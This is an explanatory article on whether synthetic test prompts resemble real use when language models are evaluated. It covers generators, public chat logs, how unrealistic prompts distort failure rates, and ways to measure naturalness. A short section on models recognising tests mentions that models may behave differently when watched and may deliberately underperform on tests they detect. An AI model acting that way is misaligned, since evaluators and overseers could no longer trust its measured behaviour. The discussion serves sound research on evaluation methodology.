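# Do synthetic test prompts resemble real use? The ecological validity of prompt generators for testing AI models

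## What are synthetic test prompts, and what does ecological validity ask of them?

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to get a reply. Developers and researchers test these models by sending them sets of prompts and scoring the replies. Some test sets consist of *organic prompts*, which people wrote to a system for their own purposes rather than for a test. Very often, though, the test input is a *synthetic prompt*, one that a template, a sampling procedure or another language model produced. The procedure or model that produces synthetic prompts is a *generator*, and the model under test is the *target model*.

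Generators come in three main families. A template generator takes a fixed sentence with a gap and puts one filler after another into the gap. A graph-sampling generator starts from facts stored as a network, in which the points are things such as countries, agencies and documents, and the lines between them are relations such as "issues" or "has as its capital". It picks a path through the network and turns the path into a question. A language model can also write prompts from a seed, which is an instruction or a few examples supplied by a tester. The four made-up examples below show what each family might produce about renewing a passport, and what a person might type.

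| Source | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Template, with the fillers "passport" and "Canada" | What documents do I need to renew my passport in Canada? |
| Graph sampling | What is the renewal fee for a passport issued by the country whose capital is Ottawa? |
| Language model | I'm travelling to Portugal in March and just noticed that my passport expires in April. Could you explain how to renew it and how long it usually takes? |
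| Person | passport runs out april flying lisbon 12 march is that ok or do i need the fast one |

The graph question has a single correct answer that the tester can look up, but someone renewing a Canadian passport wouldn't need to ask it, because they already know the name of the country. The language model's version is much closer to the person's. It is recognizable as synthetic mostly because it is tidy, with full sentences, a polite request and every relevant fact in order. The person doesn't ask how to renew anything, and the reader has to work out what "the fast one" is.

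Real prompts can be odder still. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) give a representative example in *WildChat*, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT: "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which contains no request. Another user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message asked for a web page that splits a bill. The researchers observe that natural prompts often leave so much unstated that the user needs more than one exchange to get help.

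### Why testers generate prompts

Collecting organic prompts takes a lot of time and computing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran a free chat website for five months to gather a million conversations, and serving the models took several thousand hours on A100 data-centre chips. A template can be written in an afternoon. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, point out that companies that already hold their users' conversations rarely publish them, because customers expect privacy and the data has commercial value. They also describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which a developer wants test data from the conditions of actual use, but those conditions don't exist until the product is released.

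A generator also gives the tester control. A log of real conversations may hold thousands of questions about American passports and none about Bhutanese ones, whereas a template covers every country once. The tester can also know the right answers in advance, as Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *AvalancheBench*, a test of AI agents that analyse business data. Representative company data is rarely public, so they write a specification of a fictional travel agency and generate its records from that. Polished advertising images have no direct effect on clicks in these records, but they more often show popular subjects such as festivals. An analysis that ignores subject puts polished images 8.35% ahead, and comparing only images of the same subject shrinks the gap to 3.88%. The testers know that the direct effect is zero because they set it to zero, whereas they could only have estimated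 it from a real agency's records.

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) illustrates a whole pipeline of model-written prompts. The study tested whether a chatbot that offers emotional support becomes less safe when its developer tells it to be warm and validating. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, wrote the test messages in the voice of people in difficulty. It was instructed to write one to four sentences of everyday language per message on four subjects: academic and work stress, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. Each message had to describe a clearly unhealthy behaviour, show the writer's motive or emotion, and ask for something that a safe assistant should not simply agree to. The model wrote 40 candidates per subject, and one author removed near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, leaving 20 per subject,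 or 80 in all. Six target models answered each message under three different system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), and another language model, the *judge*, scored the 1,440 replies.

On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for suggesting human or professional help fell from 1.26 with no system prompt to 0.75 with the most validating one. Every model answered the same 80 messages under all three conditions, so the comparison is fair for those messages. It doesn't show how often such failures would happen to actual users, since unrealistic prompts can raise or lower a failure rate. The only check on the messages' realism was one author's judgement. The instruction also required enough context that nobody could mistake the behaviour for normal or healthy, but a person in distress may well be vague about that context.

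### Ecological validity

The doubt here is about the study's *ecological validity*, the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions to which the tester wants to apply the conclusions. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term in the 1940s with a narrower meaning, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. Grey hair, for instance, is a cue to age, and its ecological validity is high wherever most grey-haired people are old. Brunswik used a separate term, *representative design*, for the requirement that an experiment sample the situations it draws conclusions about.

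Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains that demand as ordinary sampling theory. Psychologists who want to draw conclusions about people in general recruit many subjects. Yet Hammond complains that in studies of how accurately people judge the character of others, a large group of subjects would often judge only one person, and the psychologist would then report a finding about judging people in general. Brunswik called this a double standard. A result generalises only to what the experimenter has sampled, whether subjects or situations.

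Testers of AI models can easily develop the same habit. Their subjects are the target models and their situations are the prompts, so a study with six models and one generator draws all its situations from one source. Brunswik also demanded more than variety. *Keep it real*, an article on experimental control in neuroscience, explains that a representative sample preserves how often each feature occurs and which features occur together. A template that runs through a list of countries produces as many prompts about Vatican passports as about Indian ones. Its *prompt distribution*, the frequency of each kind of prompt, is flat, while the distribution in real use is far from flat.

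By the 1970s psychologists were using "ecological validity" to mean something closer to representative design. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, protested that they were confusing the two terms and reducing both to clichés. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both senses, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. That connection is useful for thinking about prompts. In Lalwani and Salam's messages about substance use, every message that mentions alcohol also includes an unhealthy plan, because the instruction required one. Outside the test, someone who mentions wine may only want to know which one goes with fish, so a mention of alcohol is a better sign of danger in the test than in ordinary use.

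A more damaging complaint is that the newer sense is vague. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, describe a late nineteenth-century dispute about Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch and timed their escapes. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the set-up unnatural without identifying a concrete fault in it. Holleman and colleagues think psychologists still argue in Mills's way. They cite Hammond's remark that there is "no such thing" as a real world, since nobody has said what its properties are, and they advise researchers to name the particular context instead. For example, an experiment on where people look while they bake a cake together tells us about cake-baking. The Open Encyclopedia of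 Cognitive Science likewise warns against using the term to tick a box for one's own work or to attack other people's, but describes the discussion as worthwhile when researchers specify whether they mean the setting, the stimuli or the responses.

The critics are right about the loose usage. Their objection doesn't apply to the definition above, but only because that definition requires the tester to say which conditions the conclusions apply to.

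Ecological validity also differs from construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. In the well-being study, this concerns the scoring. Lalwani and Salam checked it by rating 144 replies themselves and comparing their ratings with the judge's, and they report moderate to substantial agreement. External validity is whether a conclusion holds outside the study, for example with other models or in other languages. De Vries and colleagues treat ecological validity as the special case in which "outside" means naturally occurring situations. A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. For example, a test built from organic prompts can be ecologically valid but lack construct validity because its judge cannot tell good advice from bad.

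### Five departures from real use

In 2020, before ChatGPT, De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning applied the idea of ecological validity to what they call language user interfaces, meaning software that a person operates in ordinary language, for example to query a database or reserve a table. They worried that researchers were raising scores on benchmarks (standard test sets) that had little connection to anything people would want to use. Their ideal procedure starts with a group of people who would benefit from an interface for some task. The researchers record these people using a simulated version, in which a human "wizard" carries out the requests, and train a model on the recordings. People from the same group then try the model and say how satisfied they are.

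By their count, benchmarks departed from this in five ways. One is synthetic language, which includes the templates and grammars used at the time. A grammar that can join phrases freely soon produces sentences that nobody would say. For example, a single question in the CFQ benchmark asks whether a man's sibling married a certain woman, influenced a film's art director, director and executive producer, and influenced somebody else.

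The remaining four departures arise even when people write the text: artificial tasks, writers who are not prospective users, scripts that prime the writer, and interfaces that allow only one question. The clearest case is a large dataset of questions about photographs. Researchers built it partly with blind people in mind, but sighted crowd workers wrote the questions, under instructions to stump a "smart robot". When a later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people, the questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% of them required reading text in the picture, and many photographs were too poor to answer from. Existing models struggled with these questions. Scripts affect wording more subtly. One participant, whose script called for a Chinese restaurant in the south of a city, asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and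 colleagues suggest that hardly anyone would type more than "Chinese restaurant" or "Chinese food" without a script. Single-question interfaces exclude questions that depend on what came before, which made up 36% of the questions in a small corpus of database conversations they cite.

A prompt is not organic just because a person wrote it. A crowd worker who invents a question for pay has no use for the answer, and the question reflects that. De Vries and colleagues considered artificial tasks a good way to try out new modelling ideas, but they objected to chasing small improvements on them. Because natural data is expensive to collect, they proposed starting with the test set, where a small amount is enough, and accepting training data that is less natural.

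### Two public chat logs

Researchers who want organic prompts mostly turn to two public collections. Zheng and colleagues gathered one of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, between April and August 2023. It contains one million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses (a rough count of users). Their site was free and required no registration. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side in a section called Chatbot Arena, and a public leaderboard encouraged them to return. Zheng and colleagues report that most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Most questions were about coding and software, and some clusters of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a later analysis, classes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and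 compare models. On a strict definition, then, an unknown share of these prompts is not organic, because people typed them to test the models.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site for hosting machine-learning demonstrations. Users agreed to the publication of their conversations in return for free access. Between April 2023 and May 2024 this produced 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, in 68 languages; 53% of the turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% fell under creative writing and similar assistance and 7% under coding. Zhao and colleagues expect that people in IT and readers of the Reddit forums that shared the link are overrepresented. They also suspect that anonymity attracted users who wanted to say things they would avoid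 saying on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10% of user messages as toxic. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, shows a distinctive cluster in each: requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Studies disagree about whether WildChat represents AI users in general. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat data on the assumption that the log covers the full range of how people use AI. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot users' requests over six months of 2024. In WildChat, over a longer period, they fell from 32% to 17%, while requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest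 users. The log also contained many prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which look as if they came from programs rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Their view is better supported, because they compared WildChat with a second population. But Copilot is not a neutral baseline either, because it belongs to a search engine, so one would expect more lookups there.

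The wider population is far larger than the one in either log. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The original releases of both logs end well before that date.

Suppose a passport office wants to test a chatbot for its website. Prompts from WildChat would be authentic but mostly irrelevant. The office needs messages from people who have an expiring passport and a flight already booked, some of them writing in a second language. A careful generator might produce prompts that resemble those messages more closely than a million real prompts from a site for developers. The office has to decide which users and tasks its test should represent before it can judge whether the prompts are realistic.

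## How can unrealistic prompts make failures look rarer or more common than they are?

Suppose the passport office has decided which users and tasks its test should represent, and now wants to know how often its chatbot will fail them. That failure rate is an average over a prompt distribution. The office can sort prompts into kinds, multiply the share of each kind by the chatbot's failure rate on that kind, and add up the results:

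failure rate in use = Σ pₖ rₖ(use)

Here k stands for a kind of prompt and Σ for a sum over all kinds. The share of kind k among the prompts that people type is pₖ, and rₖ(use) is how often the chatbot fails on them. A test made of synthetic prompts has its own shares, qₖ, and its own failure rates, so it yields another average:

failure rate in the test = Σ qₖ rₖ(test)

### Mix and phrasing

These averages can differ because the generator produces the kinds in the wrong proportions, or because the chatbot fails at a different rate on generated prompts than on real prompts of the same kind. To separate the two causes, consider Σ pₖ rₖ(test), which is what the office would measure if it kept its generated prompts but put them in the right proportions. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

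use − test = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) rₖ(test) + Σ pₖ (rₖ(use) − rₖ(test))

The sum containing (pₖ − qₖ) is the *mix term*, the error from wrong proportions. The other sum is the *phrasing term*, where "phrasing" covers every difference between a generated prompt and a real one of the same kind, such as missing facts or spelling mistakes. When the total is positive, the test makes failures look rarer than they are.

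An invented example shows how large the error can get. Most users write short, vague prompts, and the generator mostly writes long, complete ones.

| Kind of prompt | Share in use | Share in test | Model A fails, in use | Model A fails, in test | Model B fails, in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and vague | 80% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Long and complete | 20% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The tester measures a failure rate of 6.5% for Model A (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%). The rate in use is 25%, so the test result is 18.5 percentage points too low. The mix term accounts for 10.5 of these points (0.7 × 20 − 0.7 × 5). The phrasing term accounts for the other 8 (0.8 × 10), because 80% of real prompts are short and Model A fails on these 10 points more often than on the generator's short prompts.

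Model B fails on 10.5% of the test prompts and on 14% of real ones. The tester would therefore choose Model A, which fails nearly twice as often in use. Giving every model the same unrealistic prompts reliably puts them in the right order only if the error is about the same for each model. Here the test understates Model A's failure rate by 18.5 points and Model B's by 3.5, a large enough difference to reverse Model A's 4-point lead.

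Unrealistic prompts can also make failures look more common than they are. This is common in safety testing, where testers deliberately include many dangerous requests. Suppose that 1% of real prompts ask for something harmful, compared with half of the prompts in a test. The model never fails on harmless prompts. It complies with 10% of the harmful requests in the test, which a generator writes bluntly, and 30% of those from real users, who disguise what they want. The tester measures a failure rate of 5%, while the rate in use is 0.3%. The test therefore overstates the overall failure rate about seventeenfold but understates the failure rate on harmful requests by a factor of three. Whether it was too harsh or too lenient depends on which rate is meant.

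This split isn't unique. If the tester calculates the effect of the change in proportions using failure rates from real use rather than from the test, Model A's 18.5 points divide into 17.5 from mix and 1 from phrasing. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing failure rates on a shared distribution, which contains only inputs that occur in both settings. The split used above has a practical advantage, however, because its phrasing term is the error that remains after the tester corrects the proportions.

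### How far off can a test be?

A tester who knows the shares but not the failure rates can still put a ceiling on the mix term. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions have nothing in common. In the example it is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, so 70% of the test prompts would have to change kind for the proportions to match. The mix term is at most this distance multiplied by the difference between the model's highest and lowest failure rates, because changing a prompt's kind can change its chance of failure by no more than that difference. For Model A this gives 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points, which equals the actual error because there are only two kinds. If the tester knows nothing about the failure rates, the difference could be as large as 100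 points and the ceiling rises to 70.

This ceiling doesn't cover the phrasing term. Treating every distinct prompt as its own kind would remove that term but make the ceiling useless. Identical text should produce the same failure rate in the test as in use, other things being equal, so the total variation distance would bound the whole error. But a generator seldom reproduces a real user's exact words, so the distance would be close to 1, which permits almost any error. With broad kinds, the distance is small but the phrasing term may be large. Testers who estimate distances from samples of text therefore have to decide which differences matter.

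The formula also treats the shares in use as fixed, but they may depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which every user first asks for a routine email. An old and a new model both write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are excellent far more often. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a merely usable one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. Yet over the two rounds the new model's average success rate is 81.1%, against 86.65% for the old one, because a larger share of its requests are difficult.

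On any fixed set of these requests, the new model would do at least as well as the old one. So the live trial favours the worse model, even though it is as realistic as a test can be, and an artificial test with fixed prompts would not. A log of past conversations has a related weakness because it records what people asked the old model. Li proves that the live trial and the fixed-prompt test must rank two models in the same order if the difference between the models on common prompts is large enough relative to the shift in prompts and to the unevenness of the new model's performance across them.

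### What reweighting can repair

If the proportions are wrong, the tester can count underrepresented kinds of prompts more heavily by multiplying each result by pₖ/qₖ, the share of that kind in use divided by its share in the test. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) explains that the weighted average over one distribution then equals the plain average over the other, provided that the first includes everything that occurs in the second.

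In the example, each short prompt gets a weight of 8 and each long prompt a weight of about 0.22. Model A's failure rate rises from 6.5% to 17%, and Model B's from 10.5% to 14%. The models are now in the right order, but Model A's rate is still 8 percentage points too low. This remaining error is the phrasing term, and weights based on the shares can't remove it because the tester has never seen how Model A responds to a short prompt from a real user.

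Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, found the same contrast in a system that sorts users' requests and acts only when it is confident enough. When they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, its precision, the share of its actions that were correct, fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then acted on less than half of the requests. In another experiment, they kept the mix of requests the same and changed the outcomes that went with them. Reweighting had no effect there, because each kind of request kept the same share and so had a weight of 1. Only freshly labelled examples restored precision, and even for a small change, the system then handled roughly half as many requests.

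Statisticians often assume that this second kind of change is absent. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) rejects that assumption and argues that the shift researchers can observe in the inputs helps predict the shift they cannot observe in the outcomes. The paper is about applying effects measured in one setting to another, not about prompts. Still, a generator that gets the proportions of prompts badly wrong may also get their wording wrong.

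Large weights make an estimate less precise, even when the prompts are worded perfectly. In the example, only 100 of the 1,000 test prompts are short, but after reweighting, those 100 determine most of the result. The estimate is about as precise as one from 155 prompts in the right proportions.

The weights fail completely for a kind of prompt that the generator never produces. Its share of the test is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no results to apply it to. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that where the target contains inputs that the source lacks, data from the source cannot determine the relation between inputs and outcomes. More prompts from the same generator won't help. If 5% of the passport office's real prompts mix two languages and the generator writes in only one, the office can say only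 that these prompts add between 0 and 5 percentage points to the failure rate.

All of this assumes that the tester knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that specifying a distribution of prompts does not show that future use will match it. The paper says a defensible estimate may be possible for a narrow, well-defined workflow, and recommends narrower claims elsewhere. The passport office is in a fairly good position because it can count the subjects of last year's emails. The developer of a general chatbot would have to guess what people will ask for, and the chatbot itself will affect what they ask.

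### When the model recognises the test

A target model may also respond differently because it recognises a test. The formula includes this effect in the phrasing term, but its cause is different. Model A failed on 20% of the generator's short prompts and 30% of real ones. The generator's prompts may have been clearer, or Model A may have recognised a third of them as tests and failed on none of those and 30% of the rest, which would also give 20%. A tester can fix the first problem by making the prompts less clear, but the second may persist as long as anything else about the test reveals that it is a test. Recognition could also make a model look less safe, because a model that treats a request as fictional might comply with something it would refuse a real user.

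Running more tests also helps less when a model can recognize them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model applies a single policy to everything it takes to be a test, its answers to thousands of prompts mostly provide repeated evidence about that policy.

### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

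The discussion so far assumes that a test is meant to estimate a failure rate in use, but many tests have another purpose. In his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook replied to critics who dismissed laboratory experiments as artificial. He argued that experimenters often don't intend to generalise from the laboratory to ordinary life. They may instead want to know whether something can happen at all, however rarely, or whether people behave in the laboratory as a theory predicts. An artificial setting can even strengthen a finding, if the effect appears under conditions that should have prevented it.

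The argument applies directly to AI models. If a developer claims that a model will never reveal a user's password, one prompt that extracts the password refutes the claim, even if no customer would write that prompt.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that realism can make a test less informative. Suppose a motorway is wet, either because it rained or because somebody washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet motorway, but somebody may have washed them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a motorway. Similarly, a tester may want to know whether a model works out passport fees from a fee table in its instructions or repeats figures it memorised in training. A realistic question about Canada won't settle this, because both explanations predict the correct fee,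 but a question about an invented country with an invented fee will, because the model can't have memorised that fee.

I think the defence succeeds only for the claims Mook had in mind, and researchers easily go from saying "this can happen" to saying "this happens". *On effects that do occur* (2023) criticises social psychologists for now studying almost nothing but effects that can be made to occur. Its main example is an experiment in which people rated food additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than additives with easy names. Later researchers got the same result with the original ten names, but found no relationship with 50 new names generated by a standard procedure. The original experimenters weren't being dishonest, since researchers normally choose materials that give a predicted effect its best chance of appearing.

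Testers who write prompts to provoke a failure are doing the same thing, so we can learn little about ordinary use from the share of their prompts that succeed. An important difference from psychology is that attackers look for prompts that break a model and share the ones that work, whereas nobody looks for additive names that frighten people. A failure that no ordinary user would trigger may therefore become frequent soon after somebody discovers it.

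### Rare failures

The other main reason to test with unrealistic prompts is that some failures are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would happen 10,000 times in a billion, but a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it.

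A tester who runs n random, independent prompts without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so the number of prompts needed is about 3 divided by the rate the tester wants to rule out. If the failure rate is r, the chance that n prompts produce no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n when r is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

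Kaur applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best put an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on a model's failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 such requests would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts, but ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. Prompts built from shared templates provide less evidence, because a model that passes one will probably pass others from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction cuts the effective number of prompts to 29% of the total, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about a million prompts.

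Even then, the bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If a model fails only on sentence fragments and the generator writes only full sentences, 300,000 clean results place no limit on the failure rate in real use. A single failure proves that the failure is possible, whatever the distribution, but not how often it happens.

Random sampling can sometimes produce reliable examples of rare behaviours, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese, if the sample is large enough. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a small language model for each of 20 WildChat prompts, a billion in all, to check methods that need less computation because they steer the model towards the behaviour. The number of responses suggests how impractical random sampling would be as a routine test.

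Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from small tests instead. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the failure, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to the even riskier ones expected in a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test prompts have the same distribution as real use, so it doesn't correct for unrealistic prompts. The misuse experiments didn't test this assumption, because a language model wrote both the small and large sets of prompts.

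Testers can use fewer prompts by deliberately over-representing the situations where a failure can occur. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the passport office's prompts concerns a child travelling with one parent, and that the chatbot can make a certain dangerous mistake only on those prompts. To keep the overall rate of that mistake below 1 in 100,000, the chatbot must make it on fewer than 1 in 100 of them. By the rule of three, 300 such prompts without the mistake are enough to establish this. A random sample would need about 300,000 prompts to include that many. The office can therefore test only prompts about such children, as long as it knows how common these prompts are, is right that the mistake occurs nowhere else, and words the prompts as worried parents would.

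## How is the naturalness of a prompt measured?

To check whether its prompts are worded as worried parents would word them, the passport office needs a measure of naturalness, meaning how closely generated prompts resemble the ones people type. Some measures apply to one prompt at a time and others compare whole sets. Nearly all need real text as a reference, so the office would first have to collect at least a small sample of genuine messages.

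### Human judgement

The simplest method is to show people a prompt and ask them to rate, say from 1 to 5, how likely it is that a user typed it. Raters use such scales differently, however, so an average of 3.8 for synthetic prompts means little until the same raters have scored real ones. Asking raters to compare two texts directly avoids this problem. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), a study of generated prompts that provoke toxic replies, raters compared two texts on a five-point scale, from A being much more fluent to B being much more fluent. But a fluent prompt can still be unnatural, like the question about the country whose capital is Ottawa, which nobody renewing a passport would ask.

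Raters can also rank prompts against each other. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked three people and three language models to rank three prompts at a time by how likely a real person would be to type them. Ties were allowed, because raters forced to separate prompts that seem equally real will order them arbitrarily. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), the people reached only 0.21 and the models 0.65. The models may agree because they share a bias, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they are better judges. Chalkidis also warned the human raters that the usual cues can mislead, since some professionals write careful requests and a generator can add typos.

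In a *two-alternative forced choice*, raters see one real and one synthetic text and must say which is synthetic. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Claude-written transcripts of meetings at fictional organisations. Before the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each transcript with a real excerpt and explained what made it look synthetic, and Claude Opus 4.7 revised it, for up to five rounds. The raters, professionals who work with meeting transcripts, read excerpts of 150 to 300 words. The researchers kept only the 24 raters who passed two attention checks, which were pairs with an obvious answer.

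These raters identified the synthetic excerpt in 213 of 378 pairs (56.3%), which Porada and colleagues point out is still above chance (p = 0.016). They succeeded in 43 of 54 pairs (79.6%) for a cruder baseline, which a smaller Claude model wrote without the revisions. If raters either spot the synthetic text or guess, and half their guesses are right, the share they spot is twice their accuracy minus 1. That gives about 13% for the OSynth excerpts and 59% for the baseline's. When raters were right, they often mentioned agendas spelled out too fully, unusually clean changes of topic and how little overlapping speech there was.

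A forced choice with few pairs can make a generator look better than it is. If the study had used only 54 OSynth pairs and raters had got 30 right, the accuracy would have been nearly the same, but luck could easily have explained it. This matters when researchers stop improving a generator once raters score close to chance. Kłeczek and colleagues do this for the generated reviews and documents in AvalancheBench. Domain experts try to pick the synthetic item from each pair, and the researchers revise the generator until the experts can barely do so. With few pairs, they would be likely to stop too early.

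Raters can also miss some faults when they read only short excerpts. One sign of a generated meeting transcript is that the participants resolve every topic they raise, but a rater can't see this in a 200-word excerpt.

The choice of raters may matter even more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), four people who didn't use language models for writing labelled 56.7% of AI-generated articles as AI-generated, but also 52.5% of human ones. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was right on all 60 articles. A tester who hired only the first group would have concluded that the AI-generated articles were indistinguishable from human writing.

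### Surface statistics and perplexity

Software can count many properties of a prompt, such as its length, its spelling mistakes and its lexical variety (the number of different words divided by the total). These counts make it easy to spot a generator that never makes a typo or always writes three sentences, but they don't measure whether anyone would want to ask the question.

Readability scores show how far a count can be from what its name suggests. The Flesch formula, which *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses to describe human and machine text, is

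206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and a higher score means easier reading. The invented message from a person earlier, "passport runs out april flying lisbon 12 march is that ok or do i need the fast one", scores about 80. The language model's tidy version scores about 69, because it has longer words. So the formula rates the person's message as easier, although it is harder to interpret. Adding two full stops to the person's message would raise its score to about 93 without changing a word.

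*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, so testers sometimes treat a low value as a sign of quality.

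But human writing is less predictable than language models' writing. When three language models rewrote personal narratives for *Voice Under Revision* (2026), all three lowered the perplexity, and GPT-5.4 lowered it from 22.8 to 17.7. The gap was much larger in *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which trained models to make AI-written text sound human. Human writing had a perplexity of 23.69, while Mistral-7B's output had 9.03. A tester who preferred low perplexity would have picked the least human text. The sensible goal is to match the perplexity of real prompts, including its spread, which *Luminol-AIDetect* found is also greater in human text. Matching the average isn't enough, because a generator could do that by mixing bland prompts with gibberish.

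The reference text must also be the same kind of writing as the text being tested. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine text had a perplexity of 30.2, lower than the 40.0 for human text in that study but higher than the human text in the other two. All three studies computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, but on different writing. The machine text looked less predictable than the human text when measured with a standard compression program, which saves space by exploiting repetition. The program reduced the machine text to 58.7% of its size and the human text to 54.1%. The two results are compatible because the program uses only repetition within the text, while GPT-2 relies on what it has learned about language in general.

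### Distances between sets

To compare whole sets, the tester sorts the prompts into categories and calculates how far apart the sets' shares are. Suppose the office sorts its prompts by length into three categories, represented by 10, 20 and 60 words.

| Length | Real prompts (P) | Synthetic prompts (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Short (10 words) | 60% | 0% |
| Medium (20 words) | 30% | 50% |
| Long (60 words) | 10% | 50% |

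The total variation distance, which limited the mix term earlier, is ½ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6.

Many studies use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* instead:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

KL(P‖Q) penalises Q for giving a small share to something that is common in P. Here it is infinite because real users write short prompts and the generator never does. KL(Q‖P) is about 1.53 because the generator writes too many long prompts, though every kind of prompt it writes also appears in real use. The two directions therefore separate the fault of missing what people do from that of doing what they rarely do. Researchers often add a small amount to every share to avoid infinite values, but the result then depends on how much they add.

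The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinities by comparing both sets with their average, M, which here is 30%, 40% and 30%:

KL(P‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.317

KL(Q‖M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.529

The divergence is the mean of these two numbers, about 0.42, on a scale from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common.

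Unlike these formulas, the *Wasserstein distance* takes into account that 20 words is closer to 10 than to 60. It is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement is the share of prompts moved times the distance they move. To turn the real prompts into the synthetic ones, 60% of them must grow from 10 words to 20, which contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6, and 40% must then grow from 20 to 60, which adds 0.4 × 40 = 16. The distance is 22 words. If long prompts had 600 words, it would be 238, while the other measures would stay the same. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits quantities such as length, whereas total variation suits unordered labels such as the user's intent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides its measurements in this way.

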